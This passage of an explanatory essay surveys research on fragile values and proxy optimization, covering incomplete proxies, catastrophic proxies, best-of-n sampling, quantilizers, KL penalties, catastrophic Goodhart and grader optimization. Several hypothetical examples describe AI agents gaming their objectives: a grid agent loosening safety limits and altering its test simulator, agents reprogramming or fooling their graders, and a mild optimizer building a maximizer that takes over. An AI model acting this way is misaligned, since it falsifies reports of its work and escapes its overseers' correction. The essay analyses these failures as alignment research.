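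The model also covers only one kind of proxy, which Neth calls a subset proxy because it includes some of the right attributes and omits the rest. One of the two other kinds he describes includes every attribute but combines them in a simpler formula, for example by adding two values without weights because nobody knows the right weights. The row with one half-weighted attribute in the table above shows an error of this kind, which reduced the total by only 3%.

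A proxy can also measure something people don't care about but that usually accompanies something they do. A doctor might use step counts to track health, for example. Neth points out that the proof of Theorem 1 still works here, because it requires only the proxy, not utility, to increase with the attributes the proxy measures. If steps and health compete for the same resources, a machine that maximizes steps will drive health to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated before. This is one explanation for why correlations break down under optimization.

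### Keeping the maximizer and changing its situation

Even a perfect maximizer of an incomplete proxy can do good in this model if people restrict what it may change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that must leave every attribute outside its proxy unchanged. Any gain in its proxy score is then a real gain. Suppose the recommendation system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Optimizing revenue and engagement quality without restriction would reduce the total to 14.1. If the system had to leave diversity and well-being unchanged, the total would rise to 19.5.

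Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider designers who change the proxy as they go. At each step, the proxy includes the attribute that would benefit most from extra resources and the one that would suffer least from losing some, and the robot holds everything else fixed. In the example, the system could first trade revenue against diversity until both reach about 5.5, and then engagement quality against well-being until both reach about 4.5. The total is then 19.9, and two more such trades bring it to the maximum of 20. They prove that this procedure converges to the best possible state under some further assumptions about the shapes of utility and cost.

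These results show that an incomplete objective doesn't guarantee disaster, but they depend on designers identifying every attribute, measuring how much each matters at the moment, and stopping the robot from disturbing the ones they have left out. Neth objects that people who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a rougher rule of running the proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. People would still have to notice the decline in time, and the machine would have to let them switch it off.

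### When one wrong state is enough

Yudkowsky's fragility argument is about objectives that are almost right. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues try to make "almost right" precise in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). In their scenario, researchers train an agent until its value function g passes some test of similarity to the human value function f, then release it to optimize the world. Any g that passes the test counts as a proxy for f, and Cross and colleagues ask whether some proxies would be disastrous.

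They define an optimizer by its effect on the probabilities of different states of the world. It starts from an initial distribution, which it leaves unchanged when its optimizing power k is zero. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit the probability concentrates on the states where g is highest. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

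This definition doesn't require any search. The Outcome Pump from the burning building would meet it if its owner could turn up its settings without limit. But the theorems do require optimization to increase without limit, so they concern extreme optimization, whatever mechanism produces it.

Cross and colleagues call a value function catastrophic if, for every optimizer and every initial distribution, maximizing it drives expected human value down to the lowest level found in any state. They call it η-catastrophic if expected human value merely ends up at or below some level η.

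Cross and colleagues' simplest model has a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 and 1. The proxy g may differ from people's valuation f in at most a fraction β of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, so that f is always below 1, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever β allows even one error. They prove this by raising the worst state's value to 1 and leaving the others unchanged, which makes the worst state the one that maximizes g. They illustrate the result with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

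| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four. If all four are equally likely initially, the chance of a crash is 25%. A Boltzmann optimizer with a power of 10 raises it to about 70%, and one with a power of 100 raises it above 99.99%. The researchers could check all four settings here. But each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so a junction with 20 switches has more than a million, and one mistake among them would be enough to cause a crash.

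People are safer if they regard many states as perfect. Since no value can exceed 1, a wrongly rated crash can then at most tie with the perfect states, so a fully catastrophic proxy must also downgrade every perfect state. Cross and colleagues prove that, if f takes at least three different values, such a proxy exists only when the test allows more errors than there are perfect states. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, it would take 101 errors. A single error could still do harm by leaving the worst state tied with the 100 perfect ones. A Boltzmann optimizer that began with equal probabilities would then choose the worst state about 1% of the time.

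### The thin spike

The real world has far too many states to count, so Cross and colleagues also study a continuous world. Each state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box, and value varies continuously from 0 to 1. A proxy g passes their test if, at a sampled state, the probability that it differs from f by more than a tolerance α is below β. For any f, and however small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes.

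The construction of g starts from f and trims its highest and lowest values by less than the tolerance. It then adds a narrow spike at the worst state, rising to 1, and a narrow dip elsewhere, so that g still covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The spike can be thin enough that sampling almost never finds it, but a sufficiently strong optimizer does, because it is now the highest point.

Limiting how steeply values can change works fairly well against the spike in a world with one dimension, but it gives little protection in a world with many independent features unless the designers know where to look. If neither function can rise or fall by more than 10 units of value per unit of distance, an error as large as the spike's must exceed the tolerance of 0.1 over at least 4.5% of the line, so a modest number of samples would reveal it. Under the same limit in ten dimensions, the region of error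 may fill less than a trillionth of the space.

Cross and colleagues don't think training would typically produce this spiked function. They call it "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strong test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with humanity. Their theorem shows that a proxy can pass the test and still fail, but not how likely this is.

### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

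Cross and colleagues' last model extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's by having the agent value every attribute that people care about. The agent's value function rises with each attribute, as the human one does, but may trade them off differently. In their example, an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant values the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can make a few good meals or many poor ones.

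A state is on the Pareto frontier if no attribute can be increased without reducing another. Cross and colleagues prove that an η-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when some state on this frontier has a human value of η or less. The restaurant's frontier includes serving as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction, and some agent that values satisfaction would still choose this.

This supports fragility less strongly than it seems to, because the test is much looser than "slightly wrong values" suggests. It requires only that more of each attribute is better, so it allows proxies with wildly wrong proportions. In the recommendation example, the worst state on the frontier puts everything into one attribute and has a total of 10, half of the best. A machine that maximizes a weighted sum comes close to that total only if its weights are wildly wrong. Giving three of the attributes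 a hundredth of their proper weight lowers the total to 10.3, while halving one weight lowers it only to 19.4.

The result also depends on which states the available resources make possible. If utility is the product of the attributes, the worst state on the same frontier has zero utility. If people would be reasonably happy with every state on the frontier, no error in the proportions can lead to a terrible one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that a fully catastrophic outcome is possible only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape.

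### From possible errors to likely ones

The spike and the half-weighted attribute are both errors in an otherwise accurate objective, but the first is fatal and the second does almost no harm. The bound in *On the fragility of values* on the damage from an unwanted extra value explains the difference. If we treat the proxy's error as the extra value, the loss is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the best state plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. If the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.01, a perfect maximizer loses at most 0.02. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) develops a more general bound, in which underrating does little harm as long as at least one reasonable option isn't underrated. Overrating is more dangerous because the machine tends to choose whichever state the proxy overrates most.

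Cross and colleagues' test limits how often large errors occur but not how large they can be, so it doesn't rule out the spike. Ordinary training has a similar weakness because it rewards accuracy only on the examples a network sees. So it matters a great deal whether training tends to produce large errors in cases nobody samples. Cross and colleagues mention evidence that learned functions tend to be simple, which would make arbitrary spikes less likely. But they add that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, so we can't yet estimate the probability of catastrophe from this evidence.

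An error can also be ruinous without falling on the worst state. Suppose training causes a machine to badly overrate one state at random. At the railway junction, a random state is worth 0.5 on average, which is tolerable. But almost every arrangement of the atoms in a city would contain no living people. If a machine could produce any arrangement, a random error might be nearly as bad as one chosen maliciously.

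Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn this idea into a theorem about average performance. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function will do everything it can to reach an arbitrary outcome, which may look nothing like the world we know. They set a safety threshold between the two robots' levels of performance and count anything below it as a catastrophe.

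Their agent knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. To reach the safety threshold V on average, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, ε)

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. ε is the average performance of an agent with an arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what people want. With less, the agent falls below the threshold on average, and its designers would have done better to use the robot that falls over.

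Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement would be prohibitively large. They imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Designers could correct this fault once they found it, but they couldn't list every such fault in advance. A single outcome here is a whole history of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. Any particular history is also very unlikely to be attainable.

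Unlike the existence theorems, this claim is about what usually happens, but it rests on a strong assumption. In the main theorem, the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout in one city is bad provides no evidence about a blackout in another. Neither human values nor anything a network learns from human judgments has this independence. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, with perfect generalization within a group and none between groups. They argue that p would remain tiny, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

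That seems wrong for broad groups. A capable agent could almost always find some way to keep the lights on and everyone alive, even if it couldn't produce any one exact history of the grid. If p for such a group is close to 1, the minimum in the example above falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. How much information a safe proxy needs depends heavily on how far judgments about familiar outcomes carry over to unfamiliar ones. A network that has learned blackouts are bad doesn't need a separate lesson for each city. But it may never have seen an operator loosen the safety limits and alter the simulator, and a maximizer will choose that plan if the network overrates it.

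## What changes when the optimizer is weaker

The theorems about slightly wrong objectives mostly describe a machine that has optimized as far as it can. Cross and colleagues conclude from their results that developers should limit how hard a system optimizes, as well as train it to have good values. How much limiting optimization would help depends on what happens when a system pursues the same flawed objective less intensely.

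Suppose a system can take any of 10,000 actions and, without an objective, would take each equally often. The proxy ranks 9,999 of them correctly, but it scores the remaining one, which is a disaster, above all the others. A system that takes the argmax of the proxy is then certain to choose the disaster.

Best-of-n sampling is a weaker procedure that developers often use with language models. The system draws n candidates at random from its base distribution, meaning the actions it would take without an objective, and picks the one with the highest proxy score. It can pick the disaster only if the disaster is among the candidates, and the probability of that is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. With 100 candidates this is about 1%. With 10,000 it is about 63%, because some actions come up more than once and others not at all.

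### Measuring optimization strength

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base distribution B and the distribution P that results from optimizing. For each action, we take the logarithm of how many times likelier the procedure has made it, and then average over the actions the procedure chooses:

divergence = Σ P(action) × log(P(action) / B(action))

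Picking at random from the top 1% of actions makes each of them 100 times more likely, so the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, let u be an action's rank on the proxy, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n makes an action of rank u about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. At the top rank, this factor is n, which gives the log n term. But the winning candidate usually ranks slightly below the top. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, and multiplying this by n − 1 gives the −(n − 1)/n term. Once n is large, sampling ten times as many candidates adds only about 2.3 nats to the divergence.

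Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, not the exact value earlier papers had claimed. With two equally likely actions, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.7 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the candidates seldom repeat. With 10,000 equally likely actions, it is too high by only about 0.04 nats even when n is 10,000.

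The table below applies all this to the example. The last column assumes that the value of the harmless actions rises evenly with their rank, from 0 to 1, and that the disaster is worth −50.

| Procedure | Divergence in nats | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random action | 0 | 0.01% | 0.49 |
| Best of 13 | 1.6 | 0.13% | 0.86 |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 1% | 0.48 |
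| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | −3.9 |
| Best of 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | −31 |
| Argmax | 9.2 | 100% | −50 |

The same flawed proxy is useful when the optimizer is weak but becomes harmful as the optimizer gets stronger. The average value peaks when the optimizer chooses among 13 candidates, and by 100 the risk of disaster cancels the benefit of choosing better actions.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, for best-of-n and a broad family of similar procedures, the average true value changes direction at most once as n increases. Optimizing a proxy harder may therefore help throughout, help and then hurt, hurt and then help, or hurt throughout. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best optimization strength from a sample of answers whose true quality the developers already know. It could easily go wrong in the example,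 because developers who checked 1,000 random actions would have a 90% chance of never seeing the disaster, and more optimization would then always look better in their data.

The best strength also depends on how we score the results. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats one drawn from the base model. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure if the reward model ranks most pairs of typical answers correctly. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, partly because they looked at average true reward instead. But the win rate doesn't measure how badly an answer loses, so a disastrous answer counts the same as a slightly worse one. In the example, the win rate peaks at 98% when n is about 99, but by then the average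 true value has fallen back to roughly that of a random action.

### Quantilizers

Best-of-n sampling still goes wrong when n is too large. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of MIRI described an agent with a firmer limit, the quantilizer. It ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks at random from what is left. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes the idea, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. The utility function then favours actions with good results, while the base distribution makes bizarre actions unlikely. For instance, a system with the goal of reducing cancer could do so by giving people some other fatal disease. People almost never propose this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even if the utility function rates it highly.

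Discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. So for any measure of harm that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the designers don't know how harmful each action is. In the example, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks from the top 100 actions, one of which is the disaster, so it causes the disaster 1% of the time, which is 100 times the base rate and exactly the limit. With q = 10%, the chance of disaster is 0.1% and the average true value is 0.90, slightly better than best-of-n can achieve at any n.

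Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it never makes an action more than n times as likely as the base model does. But Taylor proved that no procedure with the same limit achieves a higher expected utility than the quantilizer. Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-n penalizes any probability beyond a fixed multiple of the base model's, and they prove that its win rate doesn't decline as n grows.

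Quantilizers are a form of mild optimization, a name for designs that aim for good results but not the best. An older form is satisficing, which means accepting any action whose expected utility passes some threshold. A plain satisficer has no comparable guarantee, because the disaster in the example passes every threshold and satisficing doesn't specify which acceptable action the agent takes. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues that quantilizers still depend too much on a proxy utility function, and explores designs with no utility function.

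A quantilizer is safer than a maximizer with a penalty for unusual actions subtracted from its score, because the quantilizer chooses at random. *When to use quantilization* points out that the penalized maximizer still tends to settle on one fixed action, and nothing limits how bad that action could be. In the example, every action is equally usual, so the penalty makes no difference and the maximizer chooses the disaster every time.

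The guarantee limits hidden harm but not the loss of hidden benefits. Suppose 1% of ordinary human actions have an unnoticed harm of 100 and another 1% have an unnoticed benefit of 100. Imitating people would give an average of 0, but a quantilizer with q = 1% might keep only the harmful actions, for an average of −100. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilizers have the best guarantee when the hidden part of an action's value has an upper limit. If it has neither an upper nor a lower limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

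Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple tasks with deliberately bad proxies. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to stay upright and travel forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. An agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy, and they outperformed the maximizers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 1%. On the other two, a car stuck between hills and a pinball game, they did somewhat worse than imitation. These results suggest that quantilizers are safer than maximizers when the proxy is bad, but they give little reason to expect quantilizers to do much better than plain imitation.

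### When a penalty fails

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually limit optimization by penalizing divergence from the base model instead. The training maximizes the expected reward minus β times this divergence. The ideal solution is the Boltzmann optimizer described earlier, with the reward as its objective and an optimizing power of 1/β.

This solution depends on how large the scores are, while best-of-n and quantilizers use only their order. Suppose β is 10 and the proxy scores each harmless action at its true value, between 0 and 1. The disaster's probability rises from 0.01% to only 0.012% if the proxy gives it a score of 2, but to 68% if the proxy gives it a score of 100. A quantilizer with q = 1% would pick the disaster 1% of the time in either case.

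In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out which errors the penalty can handle. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. Human height is light-tailed, since nobody is twice as tall as the average adult, while wealth is heavy-tailed, with a few people a million times richer than average.

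A model could answer just as the base model does, except that one answer in t has an error of about t. These answers would add about 1 to the average reward, whatever t is. The table shows how much divergence this requires if the base model's chance of such an error falls as 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, or as e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed.

| Size of the rare error | Divergence with a heavy tail | Divergence with a light tail |
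|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 nats | about 1 nat |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | about 1 nat |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the extra reward with almost no penalty by making its errors rarer and larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if errors are heavy-tailed, some models achieve arbitrarily high reward with divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true value is light-tailed, these models are on average hardly any better than the base model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but the name overstates the result. In their theorem, optimizing the proxy adds almost no true value, whereas Yudkowsky argues that it destroys nearly everything of value.

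The result for light tails is much more encouraging. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. The proxy is still wrong about individual answers, but very high scores increasingly come from good answers. Kwa and colleagues reach similar conclusions, under slightly stronger assumptions, for a system that picks at random from all answers above some proxy score as that threshold rises. They note that this could describe a satisficer. A satisficer with a high enough threshold can therefore end up with no more true value than it would have without optimizing, just as a model under a penalty can.

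Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that light tails aren't enough without it. In their example, the proxy makes no errors about very good or very bad answers, but its errors about mediocre ones follow a bell curve twice as wide as the spread of true value. These errors are light-tailed and average zero. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from overrated mediocre answers, which are more common than truly exceptional ones. Optimizing harder therefore brings the average true value back to its level before optimization.

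To see what real errors look like, Kwa and colleagues studied two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The score distributions looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's distribution for random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would greatly overrate. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the chatbot's original behavior and raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

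This is moderately good news for models of that kind. But Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards rather than the errors in them, and they could search only a tiny fraction of all possible text. The light tails also don't explain why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that optimizing a reward model too hard reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that study depended on the true value. If so, the penalty alone doesn't explain why training on reward models has worked as well as it has.

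Capping the reward is one way to rule out heavy tails. This prevents catastrophic Goodhart but may introduce another error. Stock market profits are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with a capped reward would get the same reward whether it lost a thousand dollars or a billion dollars beyond the cap.

### Objections to relying on mild optimization

The guarantees for best-of-n and quantilizers are relative to the base distribution, so somebody has to supply one that is already safe. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks quantilizing makes sense for designers who can easily specify a safe policy but know nothing about the possible harms. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate for the base distribution, because people rarely do anything catastrophic, at least with the powers they have now. A pretrained language model already roughly imitates how people write.

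A more serious difficulty is that human behaviour also limits what the system can achieve. Suppose only one in a billion of the plans a person might propose would cure some disease. To find such a plan reliably, a quantilizer would need q to be around one in a billion, which could also make disasters a billion times likelier. Designers could instead improve the base distribution, for example by imitating people who have had much longer to think. *When to use quantilization* describes projects to imitate human reasoning as somewhat reassuring, but says they would basically produce faster thinking, not better thinking. How to train a quantilizer at all is also an open problem, according to a comment published by Forethought. Best-of-n is a workable substitute when q is 1%, since it takes only about 100 samples, but not when q is one in a billion.

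Risk also accumulates over many small selections. If a system has a 1% chance of disaster at each decision, it has a 63% chance over 100 decisions. The guarantee still holds, because the risk of acting from the base distribution accumulates too. But the guarantee is much weaker for harm that takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, each of which looks good on the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 10% makes each choice up to ten times likelier, so the whole sequence can become ten billion times likelier.

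Designers can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, which restores the original limit but leaves much less room for improvement at each step. With q = 1%, for instance, the system would have 4.6 nats for the entire plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a method for long series of decisions and shows that computing the policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The method assumes that the harm from one decision doesn't depend on the others. That may be reasonable for a system that recommends films to unconnected users, but it is less reasonable for one that manages a company, where individually harmless steps can combine into a harmful plan.

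Another objection is that a mild optimizer might build a strong one. A satisficer with a demanding target might conclude that the surest way to reach it is to write a maximizer and let it take over. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would avoid this if handing control to a maximizer is extremely unusual under the base distribution. This is a good reply for most tasks, but not for software engineering, where people write optimizers all the time. If one in 10,000 of an engineer's plans involves building a dangerous optimizer, and such plans score highly, a quantilizer with q = 1% may choose one as often as 1% of the time. So the reply works only if such plans are much rarer in the base distribution.

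Even if mild optimization is safe, competition may reward developers who optimize harder. In the example, a company that uses best-of-1,000 usually gets a better result than one that uses best-of-13. About one in ten of its decisions ends in disaster, but customers may keep choosing the stronger optimizer if the harm falls on others or takes years to appear.

Competition puts less pressure on developers to optimize harder where the returns to optimization shrink quickly. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't beat the base model more than n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 93% at n = 13, and going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises it only from 99.0% to 99.9%. A developer who pays for failures then has good reason to stop early. But the win rate is a poor guide to the value of searching further where a few exceptional results are worth more than all the others combined, as in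 drug discovery or investment. Developers in those fields benefit from searching further, and mistakes there can be expensive. Competition seems to me the hardest objection to answer by technical means, because a company that limits its own system can't control anyone else's.

### How strong is strong enough to do harm?

Whether weak optimization is enough for disaster depends first on how rare the proxy's errors are. If an error has probability p in the base distribution, best-of-n is unlikely to find it until n approaches 1/p. An error that affects one action in 10,000 therefore becomes dangerous at about 8 nats. If the thin spike in Cross and colleagues' continuous world filled only a trillionth of the space, best-of-n would need around a trillion candidates, or nearly 27 nats, to find it. The claim that any error is fatal, however small, holds only if the optimizer is close to argmax.

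Training can be stronger than these figures suggest. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could reach about 10 nats before true quality began to decline. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence, and would then almost certainly pick the disaster in the example. It would still have almost no chance of finding an error with a probability of one in a trillion. But divergence limits only the average change in an action's probability, not the largest. With the same 10 nats, a trained model could in principle make the one-in-a-trillion error 39% of the time, if the reward for it were large enough. OpenAI warns that "not all nats are equal". A quantilizer offers more protection than a penalty on the average because it limits the change for every action.

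Selecting for common errors takes far less optimization. If one action in 100 were a disaster that the proxy overrated, best-of-100 would pick one 63% of the time, with under 4 nats of optimization. And if nearly all high-scoring actions share a flaw, a quantilizer will select for the flaw too. A missing value can be this kind of error. For example, the recommendation system in the previous section may give up a little diversity at every step. This damage is gradual, however, so people have time to notice it.

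Rare errors can also matter under weak optimization if they are bad enough. Suppose the disaster in the example were worth −5,000 instead of −50. It would then lower the average value under the base distribution by 0.5, and even choosing the higher-scoring of two random actions would give a worse average result than choosing one at random. A quantilizer would do best with q = 100%, which is just imitation. So fragility remains a problem without argmax when errors are common among high-scoring actions, or when one mistake, such as human extinction, would be so bad that even a small increase in its probability outweighs the benefits of better choices.

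## Acting from values versus maximizing an evaluation

Best-of-n sampling, quantilizers and penalties all keep a flawed scoring rule and limit how hard the system optimizes it. Alex Turner thinks designers go wrong earlier, when they build an agent that aims to score well. In three essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, he argues that much of the apparent fragility of values comes from this design and from treating argmax as the ideal way to make decisions. He thinks an agent can pursue something without pursuing a high score for it, and that its values then don't have to withstand a search for their errors.

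### The two children

Turner and Baker imagine a mother whose son keeps getting into trouble at school, and who can choose what he cares about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about choosing plans that she would evaluate as hard-working and well-behaved. They call the first child value-child and the second evaluation-child.

At first the two boys behave alike. But evaluation-child always picks the plan that his mental model of his mother rates highest, and the model improves as he grows up. He notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. If he became superintelligent, he would search her judgment for flaws to exploit. He might find that the model gives hard work a rating of eight or nine, but gives ten million to scribbling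 certain symbols on a blackboard with his head at a certain angle, and he would then start scribbling. An equally intelligent value-child has no reason to look for the symbols, because drawing them isn't hard work.

Turner and Baker call evaluation-child's design grader optimization, in which an agent's main aim is to get a high output from an evaluation procedure. Using an evaluation doesn't by itself make an agent a grader optimizer. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is trying to have a good day. He would be a grader optimizer if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

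Grader optimization describes what a finished agent aims at, so the term doesn't cover every use of scores in training. Developers can use scores to adjust a network's behaviour without making the network aim for high scores. Grader optimization also differs from tampering with the machinery that produces the score. Suppose an AI is supposed to make diamonds, and a program scores each plan by predicting how many diamonds it will yield. The table gives three plans with invented numbers.

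| Plan | Diamonds produced | Score before the plan | Score after the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the method of synthesis | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reprogram the scoring rule | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Carry out a plan that the rule misreads | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

An agent that wants the highest score after carrying out its plan will reprogram the scoring rule. The usual remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by the current rule, which gives reprogramming a score of zero. But an agent that searches all plans for the highest score under the current rule will then choose a plan whose score is mistakenly high. Turner and Baker's argument is about this error, which remains even if nobody can change the rule.

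### Why a simple goal doesn't help

An agent with ten possible actions at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ plans to choose from. Any scoring rule that people could write will probably overrate some of them enormously. A search through all the plans finds the ones the rule overrates most, which is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse.

Turner and Baker give examples of how sensible rules for scoring plans would fail. Designers might score a plan by asking very capable simulated people to think about it for 5,000 years and write down how many diamonds it would produce. One of the many possible plans would probably have contents that impair these people's judgment and lead them to stop early and write down a huge number. A rule that counts the diamonds in existence 100 years from now might favour a plan that creates them briefly for the count. If the rule uses a humanlike concept of a diamond,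 the winning plan might produce some other object that triggers the concept more strongly than diamonds do.

None of this depends on human values being complicated. Turner and Baker consider simpler and simpler goals, including planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and playing noughts and crosses, and conclude that a superintelligent agent with real-world plans would exploit the grader in every case. They infer that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the goal. If they are right, a short description of human values would not make a maximizer safe. Complexity could still make things worse, because a rule for human values has all the problems of a rule for diamonds and can also omit some of those values.

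A reader pointed out an exception to the argument. Argmax would be harmless under a rule that assigned 1 to a particular way of sitting on a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed and narrowed his claim to say that nobody knows how to build an argmax agent that does what people want through a plan they could not have specified themselves. But people want powerful AI largely for plans of that kind.

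Choosing at random among the plans with top scores may not help either. Suppose plans have 100 steps with ten options each, and an agent can manipulate the grader through one specific sequence of 60 steps. The other 40 steps can be anything, so 10⁴⁰ plans contain the manipulation. If building a second AI that does the manipulating takes 50 steps, 10⁵⁰ plans contain that. A random choice among these plans is then ten billion times more likely to build the second AI than to manipulate the grader directly. This objection applies even if the agent doesn't take the single best plan, but it assumes that the choice is spread evenly over all possible plans, so a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour avoids it.

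Another proposal is to increase the grader's intelligence along with the agent's, on the theory that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner and Baker reply that judging isn't easier when the agent knows how the grader works and is trying to fool it. They are about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

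They also appeal to Arbital's non-adversarial principle, which is that designers shouldn't build a system that searches for ways to hurt them, even if they expect a safeguard to defeat the search. Similarly, a toaster designer doesn't add a small refrigerator to cool the toast while the heating element warms it. In a grader optimizer, one component searches for plans that fool the grader, and the grader has to resist them, so the designers spend resources on both sides of a conflict they could have avoided.

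### Values as influences on decisions

Turner's alternative comes from shard theory, an account of human and artificial motivation that he developed with Quintin Pope. In this account, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions, which Turner calls shards, and each influence operates in some situations and not in others. A person who values candy might have the following habits:

- When candy is in the centre of his vision, he reaches for it.
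- When he is hungry, his blood sugar is low and his half-formed plan would bring candy within reach, he makes getting it a goal.
- When he is slightly hungry and hears the word "candy", he salivates.

Turner imagines that tens of thousands of rewarding experiences over a lifetime have built up a few thousand such habits in a person. If we delete the third habit, he still values candy. He also still values it if he responds to the word "sweets" instead, or needs to be a little less hungry before he responds. But if we replace candy with flowers in every habit, he will eat flowers when he is hungry. So the underlying concept has to be roughly right, and the habits must be strong enough and active in enough situations to affect his life.

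As a rough illustration, suppose twelve habits each pull him towards a sweet shop with a strength of 1, and the wish to get home pulls the other way with a strength of 7. If he lost one of the habits, he would still go to the shop, by 11 to 7. Losing one habit changes his decision only when the opposing pulls are close. By contrast, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine that maximizes an objective that omits an attribute drives that attribute to its minimum.

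However, these two cases aren't quite comparable. Deleting one of twelve habits that all concern candy is more like slightly lowering the weight on candy than leaving candy out, and even a perfect maximizer often loses little from a slightly wrong weight. Leaving candy out would correspond to deleting all twelve habits. The example therefore shows that a value doesn't need an exact definition, but not that an agent can do without one of the values.

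An agent can also have a bad value that rarely affects what it does. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself and isn't already in the house, his other values lead him to stay away and try to change. A value that took over only when someone saw a particular QR code would also do little harm in most people's lives. An argmax agent wouldn't have the same protection if a flaw in its scoring rule gave the highest score to showing itself the code, because it would then seek out the code.

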